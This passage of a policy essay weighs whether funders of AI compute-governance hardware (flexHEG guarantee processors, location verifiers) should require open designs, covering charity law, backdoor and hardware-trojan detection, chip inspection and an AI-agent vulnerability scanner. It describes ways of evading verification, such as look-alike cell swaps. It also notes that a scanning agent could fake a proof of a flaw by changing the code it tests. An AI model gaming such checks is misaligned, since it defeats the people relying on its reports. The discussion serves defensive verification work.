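Publication also comes too late to prevent some duplication. The flexHEG teams had the same 12 months to build their prototypes, so those that published at the end could not have saved each other much work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered grantees contact with a "light-touch community" of other flexHEG builders, which may have done more to prevent duplication within the round than any licence. Some duplication is also worth paying for, such as funding two teams with different ideas while nobody knows which kind of tamper sensor will hold up.

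Funders also have reason to worry about depending on a single supplier. A company that owns the only working location verifier could raise its price, drop the product, or sell itself to a chipmaker that doesn't want a verifier. With an open design, a second manufacturer could take over, as long as it can get the parts and the test files. It would also need customers, and Tech Policy Press' *Unlocking Innovation* reports that participants in a 2023 roundtable on open scientific hardware complained that US federal procurement overwhelmingly favours "known entities". An open design might therefore still have only one supplier, although the possibility of competition may restrain that supplier's prices.

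### What American charity law requires

Some funders also have a legal reason. An American charity keeps its tax exemption only if it serves a public interest rather than a private one, and a grant that helps a company develop a product for sale can look like a private benefit. Publishing the results is one way to show that the grant also benefits the public.

Treasury Regulation 1.501(c)(3)-1(d)(5), in the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), sets the test for scientific research. Research is in the public interest if it meets any one of these conditions:

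- The results, including any patents and processes, are available to the public on a non-discriminatory basis.
- The research is for the federal government, a state or a local government.
- The research aims to benefit the public. One example is research to obtain scientific information that then appears in a thesis, a trade publication or any other form open to the interested public. The sponsor may still own the patents.

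None of these conditions mentions an open-source licence. Non-discriminatory access could presumably mean a paid licence on the same terms for everyone. The regulation even allows an exclusive licence if that is the only practicable way for the public to benefit from a patent and the research also meets one of the other two conditions.

Hardware presents an extra difficulty because the regulation excludes work that businesses ordinarily do as part of their operations, such as designing equipment. The closest precedent is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 65-1* (1965), on a foundation that gave grants to develop labour-saving farm machinery. The foundation patented the successful machines, licensed manufacturers to build them, sometimes exclusively, and spent the royalties on more machines. The IRS refused it tax exemption, holding that the design work was commercial rather than scientific and that licensing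 selected manufacturers benefited the public only indirectly. An AI safety funder might want to do something uncomfortably similar with secure enclosures.

Open-sourcing everything does not guarantee tax exemption. In *Determination Letter 201505040* (2015), the IRS denied exemption to an organisation that developed open-source media tools, even though it published source code, user guides and wikis. The IRS treated the work as routine product development.

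The IRS is stricter about secrecy than about patents. *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) concerns a tax-exempt research organisation that took on projects for industrial sponsors. The organisation could delay publication for as long as a sponsor reasonably needed to secure a patent. But if it withheld results to protect a sponsor's business secrets, the project no longer counted as research in the public interest. Publishing the patent alone was not enough, because the organisation had to disclose substantially all the information that would be useful to the public. The ruling did not cover secrecy for security reasons, such as the flexHEG exception for tamper-evidence designs, so a charity that relied on such an exception would have to make its own case.

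Private foundations may fund companies, but according to the IRS's *Expenditures for noncharitable purposes* (2012), they must be reasonably sure that the money will serve only charitable purposes. For an ordinary grant, the company must keep the money in a separate fund, and the foundation must exercise "expenditure responsibility". According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, this means investigating the company first, getting a signed promise to report every year and repay any misused money, and reporting the grant to the IRS. A foundation that skips any of this owes tax on the grant. It ordinarily also owes tax if it funds an activity that would make it lose its tax exemption if done on a large scale, so the farm-machinery ruling could matter even to a foundation that makes only one such grant.

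Foundations can also invest in companies. The Federal Register's *Examples of Program-Related Investments* (2016) describes a foundation that buys shares in a company so that it will develop a vaccine for a disease that mostly affects poor people in developing countries. The company must sell them the vaccine at an affordable price and publish its research promptly, but it may secure its patents first and charge everyone else the market rate. The Treasury kept the publication requirement after a commenter asked to remove it, but noted that arrangements without every element of the example might also qualify. A letter from the IRS describes a funder that checks that each grantee has a "global access plan" for making its results available and affordable in the developing world.

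Charity law therefore easily accommodates a company that patents its work, publishes it and then sells a product. A company that wants to keep the funded results secret for commercial reasons will struggle.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund cites this body of law when it warns some foreign grantees about stricter open-source commitments. Its 2024 warning was for charities. By March 2026, it had also told companies outside the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia that it might be able to fund them, but that stricter open-source commitments or other legal restrictions were likely. The fund does not explain why foreign grantees need stricter commitments, but one plausible reason is that most foreign organisations have no American charitable status. The IRS requires a private foundation that funds such an organisation either to establish that the organisation is equivalent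 to a US public charity or to exercise expenditure responsibility. Misused money is also harder to recover from abroad. If the results are public, the donor can at least show what the public received.

Charity law probably doesn't explain why the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires recipients to publish by default. The fund calls itself a "virtual fund" that helps donors decide where to give. Some of the money passes through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which donors recommend grants, and similar rules apply when such an account pays a company. But the flexHEG call referred companies to a sample award letter from Survival and Flourishing Corp, a related company, so some of their grants may not have involved charitable money. The default duty to publish still applied to them. ARIA, a British public body that doesn't have to satisfy the IRS, also requires open-source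 software.

### When a product spreads further than a design

The strongest reply to all these arguments is that publishing a design does not give anyone a reason to manufacture, support or sell it. A product that a company sells and supports may reach more users, even if they have to pay for it.

In the original version of the invented example, each operator gained $100,000 from the free verifier after spending $200,000 on integration. Suppose a company sells a finished version for $100,000 and its engineers cut the cost of integration to $80,000. Each operator then gains $120,000, which is $20,000 more than with the free design. But the company has to hire those engineers before it has any customers, and it may not take that risk if a competitor can copy the product on the day it comes out. Even Pearce, who thinks patents slow innovation, concedes that the lack of a monopoly puts off some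 investors.

In its flexHEG round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund aimed to bring components to level 6 or 7 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which roughly means a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Certification, mass production and years of support come later, and somebody else has to pay for them.

The US government ran into a similar problem with medicines. *Comments on the Impact of Public Disclosure on Patent Rights in Information* cites a 1968 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, on obstacles to using the results of government-sponsored research in medicinal chemistry. To connect the researchers it paid with the private developers who might be needed to bring a drug to market, the health department then encouraged universities to secure rights they could license to industry. In 1980 Congress passed a law that, as GAO describes it, lets non-profits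 and small businesses keep title to most inventions they make with federal money. So officials found the argument for exclusive rights convincing, although this history doesn't show how many drugs would have reached patients without them.

Sometimes a funder needs a supplier. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Neglected No More*, the Gates Foundation wanted a secure supply of genetically modified mice with a human-like immune response for vaccine research. After several unsuccessful attempts, it turned to a company that had promising mouse technology and needed capital. A published breeding protocol would not have helped much if a laboratory needed the mice within a month.

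This reply is convincing for enclosures and processors, which someone has to manufacture and maintain, but it is a weak argument against publishing research findings or protocols. A funder can also pay for the support that an open design lacks. For example, the Sloan Foundation's funding for open research tools goes mainly to institutions, maintenance and adoption rather than individual development projects. An AI safety funder could similarly pay a company to maintain an open location verifier for its first few years.

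A product or open design won't spread far if operators gain almost nothing from using it. But if a regulator required location verification, companies would have a reason to make verifiers, and operators would have to buy them at almost any price. An open design would be especially valuable then because it would make it harder for the first supplier to overcharge.

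## Does an open design let rivals trust the same chip?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used to train any single AI model. Each would want proof that the other was complying. A device attached to every AI chip could supply that proof by counting the chip's operations, but it would also have access to some of the country's most valuable data. A Chinese operator would worry that an American device might copy its models or switch off its chips in a crisis, while an American inspector would worry that a Chinese device undercounted.

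Rival governments both worry about backdoors, hidden functions that give someone secret access or control. A company that buys a security chip normally relies on the maker's reputation or a certificate, but neither helps if the maker may be working for the other government. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) plan for cases in which a chip's designer, manufacturer and user all conspire against the inspector.

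Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it would be extremely difficult to find a neutral party that all major powers trust to inspect everything and report only whether each side had complied. They propose using a device instead, and conclude that its design must be fully open source. This is a stronger reason to publish than avoiding duplicated work, because a closed device might be useless for verifying compliance between rivals. No rival governments have adopted such a device, though, so only argument supports the claim. A rival also needs to trust the chip in the data centre, and a published file only describes what that chip is supposed to be.

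### How a flexHEG would work

A flexHEG puts an AI chip and a guarantee processor inside one secure enclosure. In the design that Petrie and Aarne favour, data and instructions can reach the AI chip only through a component called an interlock. The guarantee processor can read what passes through the interlock, encrypt what leaves and, if the rules require it, stop the chip. It can then sign a statement that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing anything else about the model.

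If each chip kept a single running total of operations, some could be counted twice when chips exchange results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. To avoid this, each interlock keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data, and sends the whole list with anything it transmits. The receiver keeps the higher count for each chip. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

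The enclosure erases the device's secret keys when its sensors detect an attempt to open it, so a tampered device can no longer sign anything. It can also destroy the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The rules will have to change as AI changes, so control of the device depends on who can approve updates. A flexHEG would install an update only if at least k of n named parties had signed it. With two states and k = 2, each could veto any change, including an urgent security fix. With five states and k = 3, three allies could impose new rules on the other two. An update could also change who approves later updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within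 a set range.

Voting does not protect an owner who loses the vote, so David "davidad" Dalrymple, who came up with the flexHEG, wants some protections that no update can remove. In his conference talk *flexHEG*, he requires that the device never help an authority spy on its owner, whatever firmware it later receives. The authority must be able to block forbidden computations even if a foreign government is helping the owner. The owner must also know that nobody has a secret off switch, and the device should work behind a data diode, a connection that lets data in but not out. An owner can check a promise about all future firmware only by examining the hardware and any code that updates cannot change, so an open design matters most here.

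### A processor small enough to publish

NVIDIA is unlikely to publish the design of its AI chips so that foreign governments can check them, but Petrie and Aarne argue that it would not have to. A guarantee processor can be smaller, simpler and slower than an AI chip, so its developers could publish the whole design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. The interlock treats the AI chip as a black box and monitors only its inputs and outputs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open processor, perhaps based on an existing open security chip such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, would take 10 to 40 person-years.

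This argument is convincing for the processor's own logic, but less so for everything around it. Watching what goes in and out is enough only if there is no other route in or out, and a closed AI chip could contain a hidden one. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy that isn't functionally part of the rest of the chip. A separate guarantee processor makes this harder, but somebody still has to check how it is connected. The enclosure is also a problem, because the makers of the highest-rated enclosures publish little about how their products resist tampering.

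The processor may not be very small, either. Ideally, it could redo the work of one of the 192 processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, and its encryption hardware would handle 800 gigabits per second. Those are demanding targets for a chip that is supposed to be simple enough for outsiders to understand.

### From source code to firmware

Publishing the firmware's source code lets each side's experts look for a backdoor, though they may miss one because a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary bug. The search is easier when there is less code. Baker and colleagues contrast Linux, which has millions of lines, with some open-source hypervisors (programs that keep several operating systems apart on one machine), which have only tens of thousands. They note that people have found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in Linux in recent years. Short programs are also easier to prove correct. Davidad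 cites a project by DARPA, an American military research agency, as showing that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs. Rivals could each check a proof of correctness on their own computers, though it would cover only the properties that somebody thought to specify.

However, the device runs compiled firmware, and a compromised build server can add code that is not in the source. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, hackers used the company's build server to insert code into updates for its network software, which went to many customers in industry and government. Nobody could have found the change by reading the source. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) compares two defences.

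A reproducible build always turns the same source code into exactly the same file, so each government can compile the published source and compare the result with the firmware on offer. Setting this up is laborious because timestamps, the order of files and other accidental details can change the output. Debian, a free operating system, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image, and 2.0% of the packages in its 2023 release were still not reproducible. Digital signatures inside firmware are especially difficult because signing usually involves a random number. A guarantee processor's firmware would be far smaller than Debian, so its developers could probably manage a reproducible build if they planned for it from the start.

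An attestable build runs the compiler inside a protected area of a processor, which signs a record of the source code that went in and the file that came out. In tests by Hugenroth and colleagues, this added 42 seconds at the start and about 14% to the build time. The method also works for closed source code. But users have to trust the company that made the hardware, and the prototype uses technology from Amazon, which Beijing has little reason to trust. Running a reproducible build on protected hardware from several vendors could improve this, because a user would need only one vendor to be honest.

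An ordinary reproducible build is probably the better choice for rival states because neither has to trust the other's machines. They would still have to check the compiler, because a compromised one could give both of them the same bad file.

### From source code to silicon

The corresponding check on a chip is much harder. Baker and colleagues describe two steps. First, inspectors strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the layout the factory was supposed to use. Second, they must confirm that this layout implements the published design, either by working backwards from the layout to the circuit or by rerunning the design tools. Those tools may not produce the same layout twice, and running them for a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout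 to its source code as an open research challenge.

Inspectors can check a chip against its published RTL, but they also need the layout, so even a fully open RTL design usually requires some private disclosure.

Stripping a chip destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends cut-and-choose, in which the suspicious party picks some chips at random to destroy and uses the rest. Examining one chip would be enough if the factory had altered them all, but a careful saboteur would alter only a few. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry worker who uses a separate mask to put a trojan, a hidden malicious circuit, into a small part of a batch.

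### How many chips to destroy

If a fraction p of the chips is altered, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as the sample is a small part of the batch. If 1% are altered and the inspectors examine 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only 0.1% are altered, they need about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, the sample needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the fraction altered.

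This assumes that inspection always detects an altered chip. If it detects one with probability d, p × d replaces p in the formula. With d at 50%, inspecting the same 300 chips gives only a 78% chance of finding an altered one.

| Share of chips altered | Chance of recognising an altered chip | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 300 |
| 1% | 50% | 600 |
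| 1% | 10% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 30,000 |

The figures also hold only if misses happen by chance. If the microscope cannot show a particular kind of change, d is zero for that change and no sample is large enough to detect it.

The cost of destroying sampled chips is another reason to keep the guarantee processor separate from the AI chip. Baker and colleagues price an NVIDIA H100 AI chip at $30,000, so destroying 300 would cost $9 million and destroying 3,000 would cost $90 million, not including the microscopes. Destroying the same number of small security chips should cost a tiny fraction of that.

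Whether 1% is an acceptable threshold depends on what the inspector fears. In a data centre with 100,000 devices, a government that had altered 1% of them could hide only about 1% of its computation, which may not matter for a limit on very large training runs. But if the fear is espionage, a single altered device might leak a valuable model, and inspectors would have to destroy 95,000 of the 100,000 devices to have a 95% chance of finding it. An owner who fears espionage would do better to physically restrict what the devices can transmit. Baker and colleagues also recommend this, often by keeping the devices off the internet.

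### What a microscope can find

The best evidence on detection rates comes from an experiment that Puschner and others published in 2023. They used an electron microscope to photograph the backs of four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Each chip differed from its layout in a few places, to simulate a saboteur's changes. The team searched for these differences in the standard cells, the predesigned blocks that make up a chip's logic. According to Electronics For You, it found every change in the three older chips, and raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, add that all the missed changes and most of the false alarms involved the 28-nanometre chip.

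One false alarm per 3,000 cells is a good rate, but a person has to investigate each alarm. Four chips averaged about 125 alarms each, so 300 similar chips would produce about 37,500.

Puschner's team could not tell whether the misses at 28 nanometres came from poor images or from the cells themselves. Dorschel and colleagues reused the images, combined 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove noise, and compared every pair of equally wide cells with different functions. On a scale where 1 means that two cells look identical, the average similarity was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs were indistinguishable at 28 nanometres, one at 90 and one at 40. The misses at 28 nanometres therefore come largely from the cells, and sharper pictures of the same kind would not remove the problem.

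Their improved method caught every change in the original test, on all four chips. But those changes were fairly easy to spot, and a knowledgeable saboteur would use the look-alikes. To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues swapped a handful of cells for look-alikes in the design of Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. The altered processor let any program do things that only trusted software should be able to do. They never manufactured it, but they used the same types of cell as in the photographs, and that kind of inspection would not have revealed the swap, so d is close to zero for a change like this.

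Designers can identify the look-alike cells in advance and tell their design tools not to use them, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have little effect on chip area or speed. A team that builds an open guarantee processor should probably do this from the start. However, the study covers only swaps between cells in the factory's own library, and Dorschel and colleagues think no practical defence exists against a factory that can make any change to the chip.

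Leading AI chips also have much smaller features than 28 nanometres. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports on a contest at 7 nanometres. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to protect layouts against trojans, and three experts attacked the layouts. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

This favours a separate guarantee processor made on an old manufacturing process, because such chips are easier to inspect. But the processor would have difficulty encrypting 800 gigabits per second. Petrie and Aarne allow for a compromise in which it controls separate, faster encryption hardware. Inspectors could check the processor thoroughly, but the encryption chip would remain harder to verify.

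Some methods leave the chip intact. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes shining infrared light through the back of a chip already installed in a finished product and photographing the reflection with a lightly modified digital camera. The method resolves features of about a micron, or 1,000 nanometres, so it might reveal a large extra block of circuitry but not a swapped cell. An owner could use it on every device and send only a few for destructive inspection. X-rays can show more, but Dorschel and colleagues note that current X-ray methods either need a particle accelerator or lack resolution.

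### Programmable chips and several manufacturers

The parties could make a backdoor harder to exploit instead of inspecting chips more closely. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the guarantee logic on FPGAs. Because the user loads the design after manufacture, a saboteur at the factory does not know where the sensitive logic will go. Users can also load different but equivalent versions on different devices, so a trojan aimed at one version misses the others. Both sides can audit the loaded design, as they can with firmware. They still have to trust the blank chip, although its regular structure may make it easier to inspect.

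Another option is to buy guarantee processors from three manufacturers, give them all the same instructions and compare the outputs. If one output differs, users can use the result the other two share. If the factories are in the United States, China and a third country, two manufacturers would have to cheat in the same way to falsify a result. An open design makes this much easier to arrange because every manufacturer can start from the same files.

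Voting cannot catch a flaw in the published design, since all three chips would share it, or a chip that gives correct answers while secretly leaking data. Petrie and Aarne also point out that adding manufacturers may make sabotage easier, because one compromised processor might be enough to disrupt the AI chip.

### The device in the data centre

Finally, inspectors need to know that the device in the rack is one they approved and that it is running the published firmware. The device can attest to this by signing a measurement of its firmware. If the firmware is public and its build is reproducible, anyone can compute the expected measurement.

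The signature only proves that the signer has the key, so an open design doesn't help if the manufacturer kept a copy. Each device could instead generate its own key while observers at the factory record the matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring manufacturing publish its own table of these public keys, so outsiders can check that the tables agree.

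Malicious firmware may also give a false measurement of itself. Baker and colleagues therefore think inspectors may need to scan the memory that holds the first start-up code, at least in a sample of chips.

Someone also has to prevent approved devices from being swapped during shipping or repairs. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that first set out the proposal, left the security of the assembly chain out of scope. It also suggested that checks on the device would remove the need for human inspections. That seems too optimistic, because although flexHEGs might replace inspectors of AI models, people would still have to inspect the flexHEGs. The 2025 version by Petrie and colleagues is more realistic and calls for a supply chain that all relevant parties can monitor to their satisfaction.

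### Showing the design only to inspectors

If people have to inspect the chips anyway, a company might reasonably prefer to show its design files to agreed inspectors under a confidentiality agreement rather than publish them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes something similar for mechanisms built into AI chips. International inspectors would evaluate the designs and confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips matched them, and might repeat these tests many times during development.

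Private inspection can cover things that nobody will publish, such as the AI chip itself, the foundry's layout and the positions of tamper sensors. It also has a precedent in nuclear arms control. Baker and colleagues note that for decades, the host country's staff have accompanied foreign inspectors at all times.

An escort can stop an inspector from photographing a chip's design files, but the inspector will still remember some of what was in them. A Chinese engineer who spent a month studying NVIDIA's designs would probably learn something useful for Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues reply that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the design information for leading AI chips, which may limit the harm from disclosing it, but this is unlikely to reassure NVIDIA. A computer could instead check the design and report only the result, but both sides would first need to trust that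 computer, which raises the same problem.

A closed review also depends on a few reviewers and the time they have. If the design is public, researchers whom neither government chose can keep examining it for years, and a country that joins the agreement later can do its own review instead of relying on the inspectors' word. Publication does not guarantee that anyone competent will examine the design, so a funder that wants independent review may have to pay for it as well as for the design.

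A flexHEG would probably need both published designs and physical inspection. The guarantee processor's RTL, firmware, build instructions and tests are the easiest parts to publish, and a rival state can check them on its own. The physical layout, the connections to the AI chip and the enclosure's sensors will more likely require inspectors, and a grant condition that forced a company to publish them might not make the device much easier to trust.

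## Does publication help attackers or spread dangerous technology?

Publishing the design of a location verifier could help a smuggler find a weakness in it and fake a chip's location. A rival government could also use the files for something the funder never intended, such as building better chips of its own. This second harm is harder to undo, because engineers can often repair a weakness but can't take back a design that a rival has already copied.

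### Secret keys and secret designs

The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow this principle, largely because keys are much easier to replace than designs. Each location verifier can have its own key, so if a thief extracts one, the regulator can stop accepting it and replace only that device. But if all the verifiers depend on the same secret design, one leak exposes them all.

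Publishing a design doesn't necessarily make it safer. Open-source developers often claim that it does, because more people can look for bugs. Critics reply that some of those people are attackers. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that under reasonable assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

His model covers a large system with many bugs, which testers find at random and remove. They find the easy ones first, so progress slows. After t hours of testing, the chance that the next hour reveals a failure is roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with.

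Suppose testers have spent 10,000 hours on a location verifier's firmware and K is 1. An attacker with the same access then needs about 10,000 hours to find a bug. Now suppose that hiding the source code makes bugs ten times harder to find. If the testers had the code and the attacker doesn't, the attacker needs about 100,000 hours. But if the testers also worked without the code, their 10,000 hours achieved only as much as 1,000 hours with it would have. They left easier bugs behind, so the attacker again needs about 10,000 hours.

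A company could give its own testers the code and hide it from everyone else. Anderson answered that a mass-market product may have a few dozen testers with the code and tens of thousands of outside users testing without it, so the outsiders soon matter more. This argument is weaker for a guarantee processor, which won't have that many early users. Insiders might do nearly all the testing, and secrecy would then give them a large advantage over an attacker.

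They would lose that lead if the attacker stole the design, which is a serious possibility when the attacker is a government. In the example, if the testers work without the code and the attacker has a stolen copy, the attacker needs only 1,000 hours. So a company that hides its design from friendly researchers but not from spies is worse off than one that publishes.

Anderson also described cases where one side has an advantage. Volunteers study what interests them, so they may neglect dull code, such as smartcard drivers, that an enemy government would examine closely. Some vendors repair bugs only when somebody threatens to publish them. One vendor spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame.

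Attackers also have an advantage when a system has many obscure bugs. Suppose there are a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find only about 1,000, so the chance that they include the one the attacker uses is roughly 0.1%.

The result in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005) is more useful for finding exceptions, of which security hardware has several, than as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. Anderson noted that some people took it as the general claim.

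### When secrecy works

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, by the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004), separates how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders. Publishing a map of a minefield helps the enemy a great deal and the defenders little, since the army that laid the mines can tell its own soldiers privately. Publishing a good encryption algorithm gives attackers little and lets many experts check it.

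Swire argued that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can probe the defences repeatedly at low cost. Firmware is easy to probe because anyone who owns a device can send it millions of inputs and observe the results. A tamper-responsive enclosure is harder to probe because each failed attempt may erase the keys or destroy a $30,000 AI chip. This is a good reason to treat enclosures differently from firmware.

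The value of disclosure also depends on who the defenders are. Swire thought disclosure was most useful when there are many defenders and no way to inform them without also informing attackers. For a location verifier meant to catch smugglers, the defenders are a few chipmakers and regulators, who can exchange warnings privately. Under a treaty between rivals, each government is both a defender and a possible attacker. An inspector who learns enough about an enclosure to trust it will also learn something about how to defeat it. Keeping the design unpublished would keep it from smugglers, but not from the rival government, which is the most capable attacker, unless that government agreed to trust an enclosure it had never examined.

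### Should tamper-evidence designs be exempt?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's exception for tamper-evidence designs matches industry practice. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. IBM and Private Machines make them, and neither company publishes much about how the devices resist tampering.

Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone broke an older IBM device. The lack of public breaks is weak evidence that secrecy works, because outsiders have had little to examine. Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

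Secrecy also does badly by the fund's own standard. The fund wanted attacks to be too expensive to repeat across the tens of thousands of chips that a large training run needs, not impossible for every government. Suppose a government with 100,000 AI chips destroys 50 of them to learn where the sensors are. That costs $1.5 million, or $15 for each chip it owns, and the secret no longer protects the rest. A barrier that costs $10,000 per chip to get past would cost $1 billion to defeat on all 100,000, even if the government had read the whole design.

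Designers can also give each enclosure its own secret key. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives a key from small, uncontrolled differences between devices. Petrie and Aarne suggest basing one on the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. Drilling through the wall would change those properties, so the device could no longer recreate its key. Since every mesh is slightly different, a published design would not reveal any device's key, as Kerckhoffs recommended.

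With this method, the enclosure would still need active sensors, because recreating the key might take seconds and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. A sophisticated attacker might also read the key while the device is using it.

The exemption is therefore reasonable but broader than it needs to be. A company has a good case for withholding the positions of its detectors, the thresholds that set off the alarm, and any weakness it has not repaired. Its case for withholding the general principle, the test methods, or the results of outsiders' attempts to break in is much weaker, and buyers need those results to judge the product. The funder should also check that security is the actual reason for secrecy. Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* deals mainly with security, but his later *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats competition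 as a separate motive. An enclosure company will usually have both motives.

### Faults that stay in the silicon

Public review is most useful when somebody can fix what the reviewers find. A company can update firmware in days, but once it has made a chip, it cannot change the chip's RTL or its boot ROM, the permanent code that the chip runs first.

Keeping the code closed doesn't prevent this problem. In 2019 a researcher disclosed a fault in the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. The fault let someone with physical access run unauthorised code at start-up. Apple had never published the boot ROM's source code, and it could not fix the fault in phones it had already sold.

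For hardware, the date of publication matters almost as much as the decision to publish. If a designer releases the RTL several months before manufacture, any fault a reviewer finds can be fixed before the chip is made. If the same files come out when 100,000 devices are already in use, the owners may have to choose between replacing them and living with the fault. The flexHEG clause works well enough here, because a grantee who publishes a prototype at the end of the project still does so before anyone makes a product chip. When a grant pays for a production chip, the funder should ask for the RTL to be published before it goes to the factory.

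### What AI finds in open security chips

In November 2026, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues published *MJOLNIR*, a good test of how AI changes this. They used AI agents to look for security flaws in three open root-of-trust projects: OpenTitan; Caliptra, which is for data-centre chips; and OpenPRoT, which is firmware for the chips that check a server's other components. They scanned 344 files containing 72,200 lines of code, including the RTL that connects the parts of an OpenTitan chip.

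General-purpose tools struggle with this kind of code because good defences can look like mistakes. For example, OpenTitan's firmware checks some values twice so that an attacker cannot skip the check by briefly disturbing the chip's power supply. One Mjolnir agent therefore studies the project first and summarises its design and intended defences. Other agents then examine one file each. A reviewer agent rejects weak findings, and another agent tries to reproduce the rest as tests in the project's own simulator or test system. Finally, the reviewer checks that each test runs the original code, since an agent could otherwise "prove" a flaw by changing the code first.

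The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown and relevant to security.

| Code | AI model | Runs | Cost per run | Confirmed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | $180.03 | 24 | 0 |
| Caliptra runtime firmware | Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | $31.16 | 10 of 12 sampled | 2 |
| Caliptra runtime firmware | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | $7.62 | 3 | 0 |
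| Caliptra control unit | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | $113.89 | 9 | 1 |
| Caliptra identity component | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | $39.36 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenTitan firmware | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | $47.34 | 3 | 0 |
| OpenTitan RTL | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | $146.16 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenPRoT services | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | $60.46 | 10 | 1 |

The last five scans cost $407 in total and produced 27 confirmed flaws, or about $15 per flaw, not counting the maintainers' time. When a single agent examined Caliptra's runtime firmware with Gemini 3.8 Flash, between 21% and 33% of the findings were false alarms.

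The number of different flaws is lower than 64, because several runs on Caliptra's runtime firmware could report the same one. Some confirmed flaws consist of missing safeguards that would matter only if an attacker had already got past another defence. The team did not attack any physical chips. When more than one Caliptra reviewer judged a finding, they agreed on whether it should count only 51% of the time, and the team settled the disputes by going back to the code. The low false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on a generous definition of a flaw, though leaving out every disputed finding would not have changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's perfect score.

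Mjolnir also misses many flaws. Of 34 known flaws in Caliptra's core firmware, it found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. The maintainers had fixed all 34 after both models' training cutoffs. Five scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware with Gemini 3.8 Flash found 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. This resembles Anderson's example of many obscure bugs, because an attacker's next scan may find something that all the defender's scans missed.

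Defenders can respond by scanning more. A hundred scans of the OpenTitan RTL would cost about $14,600, a small fraction of the cost of making a chip. Maintainers of three production repositories already run Mjolnir on proposed changes, so they can catch some flaws before they ship. It examined more than 800 of these changes in four months.

MacDonald and colleagues published the tool but withheld identifying details of the new flaws while the maintainers work on repairs. They note that nobody can fix boot ROM or RTL in chips already in use. Their approach is sensible because the tool helps every project, while details of an unrepaired flaw mostly help attackers.

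### How much an open design helps an attacker

Mjolnir starts from source code, design documents and test systems, so an attacker who has only a finished chip cannot use it in the same way. To copy or attack the chip, they may first have to photograph its layers and work out the circuit.

Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, tried to measure how much difference an already public design makes. They interviewed 21 hardware specialists, including themselves, and used 19 of the interviews to build a score from 0 to 10 for attacks that involve reverse engineering. The specialists rated the danger of each feature of an attack from 0 to 1. An open design scored 0.87, a partly open one 0.66 and a closed one 0.41, so the specialists thought openness helps attackers.

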